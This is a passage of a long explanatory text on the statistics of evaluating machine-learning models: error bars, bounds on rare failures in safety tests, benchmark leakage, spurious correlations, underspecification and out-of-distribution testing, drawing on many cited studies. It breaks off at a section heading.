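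Keller and colleagues applied GLMMs to 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM gave accuracy estimates close to the plain averages but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, which evaluators can partly check against the data. The estimated difficulties also showed that the chemistry questions were especially hard for these language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates.

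The other two benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test), illustrate how a GLMM splits the variance in results between and within questions. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. The penguin questions differed more from one another than the Formal Fallacies questions did, and results on each one varied less from run to run. These differences go together because, for right-or-wrong answers with this average, the variances between and within questions must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14. An evaluator who wants a better estimate of generalised accuracy should therefore write more penguin questions, since rerunning the old ones would add little, although reruns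 would help more on Formal Fallacies.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

When a model gets every question right, say 20 out of 20, the textbook formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%.

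In safety testing, developers often hope for a perfect score. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the probability that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.1%, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time.

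At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures a day, which the failure-free test doesn't rule out. The true number may be far lower, but showing that it is at most one a day would take about three million trials without a failure.

Existing safety tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. For the largest of the paper's eight test suites, with 2,100 items, the bound is 0.14%. Kaur also calculates how many clean trials would shift the odds tenfold towards a model having half of some feared harm rate rather than the full rate. This takes 458 trials if the feared rate is 1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. A clean result on AdvBench is therefore good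 evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

To get more information from each trial, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that a request will produce a harmful answer instead of only recording whether it did. A hundred requests that all failed to produce one may still have very different probabilities, and the spread among the highest indicates how much higher the probabilities would go in a larger set of requests.

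The method converts each request's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/*n*, which gives the score they expect for the worst request among *n*. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error in either direction is large for someone deciding whether to release a model.

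Measuring a small probability of a harmful answer to even one request can take thousands of samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter a model's internal values to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it on fairly small models.

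The results also show that the probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. Another language model reworded each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to accurately forecast the worst cases among the other 70%. But each request had 25 rewordings and the split was random, so nearly every request appeared in both parts. The result is therefore better evidence about new wordings than about new requests. Jones and colleagues state that they assume requests in testing and in use come from the same distribution, so their method extrapolates only to more requests of the same kind.

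### When the questions are not a random sample

All these calculations assume that test items are independent random draws from the population. This is almost never literally true, since nobody has a list of every possible science question to draw from. Kaur notes that without some assumption connecting the test to the population, even a clean test puts no upper bound on harm in use. If the test's mix of questions differs from the population's in a known way, reweighting can sometimes correct the estimate, but it can't fix the problems described below.

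Test builders often cluster questions by writing many from one template or taking many tasks from one source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how this affects scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the standard deviation of a small model's score across draws was 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual standard-error formula gave about 3.4 points in both cases, so its 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time on the ten-template tests.

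The standard correction is the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Here *ρ* was 0.74, so the design effect was 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Multiplying the standard error by √7.7 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2. *ρ* can't be estimated reliably from a test with very few clusters, so Qiu estimates it from other results.

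Clustering also weakens the upper bound on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Kaur gives the example of prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, which produces a design effect of 3.4. As a rough guide, 3,000 such prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones, so the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

**Questions chosen because models failed them.** Builders who want a hard test may keep only the questions that a current model gets wrong. If they used the model from the earlier example, which has 80% accuracy over the population, it would score 0% on the questions they kept. If it answered them again, it would score 46%, because it got some of them wrong by chance. Neither figure estimates its accuracy over the population.

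The same selection affects audits. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects, which evaluators grade by running software tests on the model's code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks), such as tests that demanded a function name the task never mentioned. Models are more likely to fail faulty tasks, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably far lower. The 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers did not review 362 of the 500 tasks.

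A test question that a model has seen in training no longer represents the questions it hasn't seen. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the reference solution or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

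OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of frontier models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. A rise in score alone doesn't show whether models got better at programming or became more familiar with the tasks.

Leaks can affect most of a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four *base models*, which have had only the initial stage of training, by giving each a test question, letting it keep writing after its answer, and looking for other test questions in the output. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval together with their reference solutions, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. With every leaked item marked wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

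That adjustment is harsh because it assumes the model would have failed every leaked question if it had never seen it. On the maths benchmark GSM8K, where 80.1% of the items leaked, the adjustment lowered ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But those 17.2 points all came from the 19.9% of items with no detected leak, so accuracy on those items was about 86%, compared with 92% on the leaked ones. Even 86% may be too high, since a model can learn from a question without reproducing it word for word, so a better estimate requires new questions.

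### New questions and withheld ones

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Existing networks were less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error can't explain the ImageNet drop, since the standard error for 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point.

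Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, so even a careful attempt to sample the same population again had produced a somewhat different one. The results counted against another explanation, *adaptivity*, meaning that years of choosing networks by their scores on the same test images had fitted them to those images. Adaptivity should have made later gains on the old test shrink on the new images. But the networks kept almost the same order on the new tests, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

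The same difficulty affects newer replacements. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested coding agents on 89 familiar tasks and on altered versions of them. The success rate of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Familiarity with the original tasks may explain some of that drop, but the altered tasks may also have been harder.

Keeping test data secret prevents leaks without requiring a new test for each evaluation. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in which outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models for NIST to run on them (NIST, 2026). NIST plans to publish each score with a measure of its uncertainty. The *AITE Overview* lists three initial tests, all combining images and text: 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons), 10,000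 on checking human genetic variants, and 3,000 on recognising public safety emergencies.

Keeping test items secret doesn't make them a random sample. They may still be clustered, and they represent only the cases that the data provider collected. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, although some generalisation might become possible once the programme has many more datasets.

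## Why networks with equal scores on one domain differ on another

A well-chosen set of secret questions can establish how often a network is right on one population, but not how it gets its answers. Networks that reach the same answers by different rules may disagree on inputs from other populations. For example, two of the fracture networks had nearly equal scores in the competition but very different scores on contrast scans.

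### A feature that works 95% of the time

Suppose a network classifies photographs as camels or cows. The animal's shape always indicates the right answer. The background (sand for camels, grass for cows) matches the answer in 95% of the training photographs but in only 10% of users' photographs, because most users visit a zoo that keeps camels on grass and cows on sand.

A network that relies only on the background is 95% accurate on test photographs from the same source as the training photographs, but 10% accurate in use. A network that relies only on shape is 100% accurate in both cases. A developer would notice the five-point gap in test scores and choose the one that relies on shape.

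Now suppose one photograph in ten is too blurred to show the animal's shape, whatever the background. The shape network guesses on those and gets half right, so its accuracy is 90% + 5% = 95%. The two networks have the same test score but are 85 points apart in use. A network could also use shape when it is visible and the background when it isn't.

| What the network uses, with 10% of photographs blurred | Test accuracy | Accuracy in use |
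|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 10% |
| Shape, guessing when blurred | 95% | 95% |
| Shape, or the background when blurred | 99.5% | 91% |

The combined network has the best test score, so training that rewards only accuracy favours it, even though it performs worse in use than the network that guesses. The link between background and animal is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but is not part of what makes an answer right.

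A network for diagnosing skin lesions similarly relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that the ink may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so the most accurate network on such data has to use the ink. But in a clinic where the network helps make the diagnosis, the ink wouldn't be there yet.

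How much a shortcut lowers accuracy depends on how the irrelevant feature changes. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. When the training faces had only blond or black hair and the test faces had other colours, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When hair colour was correlated with gender in training and the researchers changed that correlation in the test, average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. The networks must have relied heavily on hair colour, because guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%.

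Language-model agents can learn shortcuts too, and their final answers may not reveal them. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, to train agents to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which usually call for code. In one run, every factual question began with a tag that looked like a web-index label. When the researchers later put the same tag on school maths problems, the agent's search rate was 40.1%, compared with 0.9% on the same problems without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without).

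The reverse experiment, with code-like tags on the maths problems, produced little needless use of Python on factual questions. During training the agents had improved a lot on factual questions but hardly at all on maths, so Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool that an agent has learned to use well. Two tools are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the rule holds, making agents more capable could make them more prone to shortcuts. Penalising tool calls that another language model judged unnecessary removed almost all of the effect.

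### Many networks with the same score

Networks trained in the same way on the same data often have different flaws, so shortcuts can't be the whole explanation. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Some of those networks may also work on data from other distributions, but the procedure has no way to select them.

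Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic rather than a neural network. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate of transmission and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only this difference, which is 0.2 per day both when *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 and when *β* = 1.2 and *D* = 1. But the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*, where *R* = *β* × *D*. This is 30% for the first pair of values and 1.5% for the second, so two models could fit the early data equally well and predict peaks that differ by a factor of twenty.

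The best-known experiment of this kind on language models is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). It used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen noticed that crude rules work well on MNLI. One is to answer "implies" whenever the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. In the training set, 1,274 pairs supported this rule and 72 contradicted it, so it was right for 94.7% of the pairs it applied to. The rule fails on "The senator near the lawyer danced", which contains "the lawyer danced" but does not imply it.

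The researchers built a test called HANS in which this rule and two related ones fail on half of the 30,000 pairs. They ran four models on it, including BERT, then among the best language models. All four did well on the pairs where the rules work, but mostly scored below 10% on the rest. BERT got every pair that swaps subject and object wrong, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

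The result for that one BERT might have been due to chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen therefore *fine-tuned* 100 copies of the already trained BERT, training each one further on MNLI. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The copies were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of HANS, so the large spread was confined to particular kinds of sentence.

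D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of the network ResNet-50, changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Accuracy on ImageNet averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points across copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They also fine-tuned ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies differed more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test, and sampling error did not easily explain the difference.

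### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Training a frontier language model dozens of times would be very expensive, so recent experiments mostly retrain small *transformers*, the kind of network that language models use. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 of them to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Every valid string in the training data had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, properly nested, and every invalid string had neither property. A network could therefore score perfectly on such strings either by counting the parentheses or by checking their nesting.

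All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but incorrect nesting, such as "))((())(", one cluster of networks answered as if they were counting and another as if they were checking the nesting. A third, smaller cluster used only the first symbol. That rule gets half of the invalid training strings wrong, so those networks can't have been using it on strings like those in training. A correct description of the rule a network follows on the tested domain may therefore be wrong outside that domain.

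Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied differences that arise in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general data. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. The final losses, which measure prediction error, all fell within a 5% band. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using questions whose cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. Median accuracy on new questions of this kind was 89%. When a question mixed cities from the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across networks.

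Only 15 of the 278 networks scored 30% or more on the mixed questions. Selecting the 27 networks with the lowest pretraining loss would have included only two of those 15. The networks seem to have differed in how well their internal values represented the map. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates did not raise it. Training a poor network to imitate a good network's internal values also helped, but training it to imitate the good network's outputs did not.

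Comparisons between large commercial models are less controlled, because the models differ in data and design as well as in seed. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. As newer models score higher, the most they can disagree on such a test falls, because two models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each score 90% can differ on at most 20% of the questions, but this limit doesn't apply to questions outside the test.

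These differences can affect the results of research that uses the networks. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 when people graded the essays.

### Far outside the training range

For inputs much larger than any in training, the design of a network can largely determine what it does. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which output a number unchanged if it is positive and output zero otherwise. With one input *x* and one layer of such units, a network computes

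*f*(*x*) = *c* + Σ *a*ᵢ × max(0, *w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ).

Unit *i* switches on or off at *x* = −*b*ᵢ/*w*ᵢ. To the right of the last switching point, every unit with a positive *w*ᵢ is on and contributes *a*ᵢ(*w*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ), and every unit with a negative *w*ᵢ is off and contributes nothing. Collecting the terms gives

*f*(*x*) = (*c* + Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ) + (Σ *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢ) × *x*,

where both sums run over the units that are on. This is a straight line, whatever curve the network was supposed to learn.

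For example, max(0, *x*) + 2 × max(0, *x* − 1) + 2 × max(0, *x* − 2) equals *x*² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and is within 0.25 of it in between. Above 2 it is the line 5*x* − 6, so it gives 44 instead of 100 at *x* = 10, and 494 instead of 10,000 at *x* = 100.

The algebra doesn't determine how far out the line begins. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that in very wide two-layer ReLU networks under standard training, the slope in any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments, networks became almost perfectly linear just outside the training data.

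Xu and colleagues also proved that such networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Spurious correlations violate the second condition. For example, if a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, its examples don't determine what the network should do with a camel on grass. For some nonlinear tasks, engineers can build the nonlinear steps into the network so that it has to learn only linear ones. Networks designed this way found shortest paths in graphs of sizes absent from their training data. In such cases, the known structure of the task justifies inferring performance on the whole domain from performance on part of it.

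Transformers have a different weakness. They combine the items in a sequence by a weighted average, and a function called *softmax* makes each item's weight proportional to *e* raised to the item's score. In a sequence of 40 items where 39 have equal scores and one scores 1 higher, that one gets 6.5% of the weight. If larger inputs widen the gap to 10, it gets 99.8%, and the other 39 barely affect the average.

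Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, trained small transformers to work out a linear function *ax* + *b* from examples in the prompt. In training, *a*, *b* and the inputs came from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Errors were near zero on new functions of the same scale, but grew as the researchers increased the standard deviation of *a* and *b* beyond 2. One large input could also make the predictions for the other inputs wrong. For the function *f*(*x*) = *x* and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, a network predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65.

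Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly reduced the errors, which supports the explanation, although large shifts in both the inputs and the coefficients still caused problems. The results on scale are mixed, although Naim and colleagues say that scale does not solve the problem. On the related task of judging whether every number in a list is positive, Llama 3.3 70B handled large numbers better than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, as did a fine-tuned version of the smaller model. None of the three could handle longer lists, which raise separate issues.

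### A new hospital and an awkward opponent

Outside the laboratory, several of these causes can act at once. *NeuroPlast*, a paper on medical image classifiers, describes a network trained to classify skin lesions on images from Vienna. When the researchers ran it unchanged on images from Barcelona, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 65.2%, and the share of melanomas it found fell from an already low 45.2% to 18.6%.

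The same researchers trained a network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays of children in Guangzhou and tested it on a collection from Qatar and Bangladesh. Accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. The network still flagged 99.4% of the pneumonia cases, but it correctly labeled only 59.4% of the normal X-rays. Its AUC was 0.949, which means it usually scored X-rays with pneumonia higher than normal ones. A higher cut-off for reporting pneumonia might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

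Features peculiar to one hospital's images may partly explain such drops. *Mask of Truth* tested networks trained on medical images with the diagnostically relevant region removed. On outside datasets, their AUC was almost always close to 0.5, which is no better than chance, as expected if they had learned cues specific to their own dataset. But networks that saw only the relevant region often did about as badly, so background cues can't be the whole explanation.

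The best programs for the board game Go have been stronger than any human for years, and they learn largely by playing against themselves. But researchers have found that some of these programs badly misjudge kinds of position that ordinary play rarely reaches. An opponent who steers the game into such a position can win despite being much weaker in normal play.

A network's overall error depends partly on the share of its inputs that fall outside the tested domain. In a hospital, that share depends on which patients arrive and how staff scan them, but in Go it can depend on what the opponent knows. Even if positions that the program plays badly occurred in only one ordinary game in a million, an opponent who knew how to reach them could do so in nearly every game.

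### What more varied training fixes

More varied pretraining has often reduced these failures. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger image classifier pretrained on many more images. BiT was about 10 points more accurate on ImageNet, but 36 points more accurate on the pixelated images (55.5% against 19.7%). It was twice as accurate on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings (52.0% against 25.9%). BiT's size may explain some of these gains.

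The copies still differed from one another. Across 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images, a third of ResNet-50's, but 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, more than double ResNet-50's 0.8.

Varied training data seems to help in hospitals as well. Among the radiology studies that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, one network trained on data from several centres had its accuracy fall only from 92.3% to 91.1% at other hospitals. Another network's specificity fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients.

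Larger language models also become more alike across seeds. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of models with different seeds diverge during training. The predictions of larger models later converge again, but those of the smallest never do. They converged less for rare words than for common ones. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new copies of small language models and found that training was highly consistent, apart from a few outliers. These results suggest that models with different seeds behave similarly on ordinary text, but they are weaker evidence about new tasks, since Yang and Park's networks also had similar pretraining losses and still differed greatly after fine-tuning.

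Transformers can also apply rules that they did not see in training. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), researchers left one rule out of training and tested networks on it. Average accuracy in the main condition ranged from 28% to 73%, depending on the rule. Accuracy also varied with the seed, and on one of the rules three networks scored 37%, 48% and 79%.

Whether extra data discourages a shortcut depends more on the kind of data than the amount. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen reduced BERT's failures on HANS by adding HANS-like sentences to its training data. In the camel example, with a million more photographs from the original source, the background would still indicate the correct label 95% of the time, so using it on blurred photographs would still raise the test score by 4.5 points over guessing. A developer who knew about the zoo could add photographs from there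 instead. If they made up half the training and test photographs, the background would indicate the correct label only 52.5% of the time, and using it would raise the score by only a quarter of a point.

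## How to choose and read tests outside the training distribution

A developer who knew about the zoo could also test the network on photographs from there before releasing it. Planning such tests takes five steps:

1. List the expected differences between testing and use. Each row of the domain form in which the two columns differ gives one.
2. Build a test for each difference.
3. Check that the test data really lie outside the training data.
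4. Run several tests, since a network can pass one and fail another.
5. Report each result separately, beside the result on familiar data.

### Four ways to build a test

The easiest design is to leave a group out of the training data, such as one hospital or one chemical element, and test the network on that group. The choice of group determines what the test can establish. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) describes four ways to split a dataset for predicting a material's formation energy, the energy change when it forms from its elements. A random split tests predictions about materials similar to known ones. Leaving out whole structural groups tests predictions about new structures with familiar energies, while leaving out all materials above an energy threshold tests predictions about familiar structures with unfamiliar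 energies. A combined split leaves out every structural group with at least one material above the threshold. Someone looking for materials that outperform all known ones needs a split with a threshold, because accuracy on ordinary values doesn't establish accuracy on extreme ones.

Data from a new site, like the Toronto scans, differ from the training data in many ways at once, in combinations that occur in practice. Testing on them gives a direct estimate of performance at that site but doesn't identify the cause of a drop. The researchers could link the Toronto errors to contrast only by scoring the scans with contrast separately from those without it.

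Changing one factor at a time helps identify a cause. Harvard SEAS's *Evaluating how brains generalize* describes such a test for networks that predict how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. Researchers collected 300,000 image-response pairs from seven macaques and varied conditions such as contrast, hue and saturation. The networks did only about 20% as well under unfamiliar conditions as under familiar ones. This design can miss failures caused by combinations of factors, since a network may predict well with low contrast and with odd colours but not with both together.

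Testers can also search for failures, as researchers did with Go programs. A search finds rare failures much faster than random sampling, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail in use. A benchmark of questions chosen because models failed them has the same limitation.

With any of these designs, the size of the drop can mislead. A network that falls from 95% to 85% accuracy drops more than one that falls from 60% to 58%, but it is still far more accurate. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, notes that a weak model may drop little because it performed poorly to begin with.

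### Is the test set really new?

Inputs that look unusual to a person may be common in training data from the web. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, did surprisingly well on sketches, paintings and other renditions of objects, which researchers had used as out-of-distribution tests for networks trained on photographs. One study removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well. But a later paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), found that at least 6.4% of the remaining training images were renditions.

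To measure how much this mattered, they labelled 19,000 web images by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. They kept only the images that the classifiers labelled as photographs with high confidence, setting the threshold so that 98% of those labels were correct. This left 57 million images, which they used to train a new CLIP model. They trained a comparison model on 57 million random web images.

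On test sets cleaned in the same way, the photograph-only model and the comparison model were similarly accurate on photographs (39.7% and 37.0%). On renditions, the photograph-only model scored 17.8% and the comparison model 39.6%. Replacing 13 million of the training photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions from 17.8% to 40.8%. More than half of the accuracy on renditions therefore depended on having renditions in the training data, although the photograph-only model still did much better than guessing.

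Few testers can afford to retrain a model. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, used three cheaper checks on a new set of artificially distorted images, comparing it with an older benchmark, ImageNet-C:

- **Search.** They looked for similar images in a web dataset and easily found blur, noise and other distortions from ImageNet-C.
- **Difficulty.** Models did much worse on the new images than on ImageNet-C.
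- **Distance between features.** They summarised each dataset by the internal values that a network assigns to its images. The distance from the web dataset was about 70 for the new images and 40 for ImageNet-C.

The test's difficulty is weak evidence that its distortions were new to the networks. The researchers had tuned the strongest distortions until either people or a standard network did no better than chance, so the test would have been hard even if the distortions were familiar. The best models matched or beat the best of the 19 people tested, so networks can do well on distortions that are probably rare in their training data.

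For text, a search has to match meaning as well as words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. In the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, they found duplicates for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of those in CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

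Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, so withholding half of a benchmark doesn't make that half a test of unfamiliar problems. Accuracy on a related benchmark stayed at 28–30%, but guessing would score about 24% there, so this is only weak evidence that the gain was narrow. After fine-tuning on duplicates of MBPP, accuracy on a related programming benchmark rose from 55% to 67%. They recommend reporting results on a related control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

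When a company keeps its training data secret, testers have only indirect evidence of whether a test falls outside that data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, uses the training data of open models as a guide and treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that its test data are new to closed models. But a harder test on familiar data could cause the same drop, so the drop can't also be used as evidence that closed models fail on new data.

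### Seven hundred tests on materials

In materials science, tests that leave out a group are often easier than they look. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 such tests on three databases, the largest with about a million entries. In each test, they removed one group, such as all materials containing magnesium or all crystals with a certain symmetry, trained a model on the rest, and used it to predict properties of the removed group, mainly formation energy. The models ranged from ensembles of decision trees to ALIGNN, a *graph neural network*, which represents a material as a set of linked atoms.

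They scored the predictions with

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the group's mean).

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the group's mean, and negative for anything worse. On one database, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 in 85% of the tests that left out one element, and a simpler tree-based model did so in 68%. The worst results were mostly for nonmetals, particularly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

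The researchers checked how well the training data covered each test group as follows:

1. Record each material's *embedding*, the list of internal values that the trained network computes for it. For tree-based models, use the input descriptors instead.
2. Compress the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar items close together.
3. Place a smooth bump on every training material and add up the bumps to get the density of training data at each test material.
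4. Count a test material as covered if the density there is above 0.001.

By this measure, the training data covered 76% of the magnesium materials even though it contained no magnesium. ALIGNN describes elements by attributes such as their position in the periodic table, so a material with magnesium can resemble materials with other elements. But 87% of the oxygen materials were uncovered, and *R*² was near 0 on those and above 0.9 on the covered ones. Training data with at most four elements per material covered 92% of the materials with five or more. An earlier study had presented success on such materials as an emergent ability of deep networks.

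Li, Rubungo and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "out-of-distribution". A test set is *statistically* out-of-distribution if any attribute is distributed differently than in the training data, and *representationally* out-of-distribution if the test data lie outside the region that the training data occupy in the embedding. All 700 tests met the statistical definition, but in most of them, the materials lay mainly inside that region.

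More training data reduced errors on the covered groups but barely reduced, or even increased, errors on the uncovered ones. Expanding a training set without hydrogen from 10,000 to a million materials made ALIGNN's average error on hydrogen materials five times as large, and the model increasingly overestimated their energies. Such errors can be fairly consistent. On one database, predictions for oxygen materials had a correlation of 0.9 with the true energies despite a poor *R*². A model that predicts energies poorly may therefore still be useful for ranking candidates.

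Later studies of molecules report more mixed results from increasing scale. *Improving the accuracy and generalizability of molecular property regression models* (2025) tested predictions of molecular weight outside the training range. Increasing the training set from 540 molecules to 10,800 cut the typical error from 53.8 to 6.59, but increasing it further to 162,000 only reduced the error to 6.27.

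*A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) compared models of different sizes. Holding out molecules by their core structure, a common test, raised prediction loss by only about 2% compared with a random split. Holding them out by molecular weight multiplied the loss by 5.9 for a model with half a million parameters and by 2.8 for one with a billion. Scale can therefore help on molecules unlike those in training, though a large gap remained.

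### Flagging unfamiliar inputs in use

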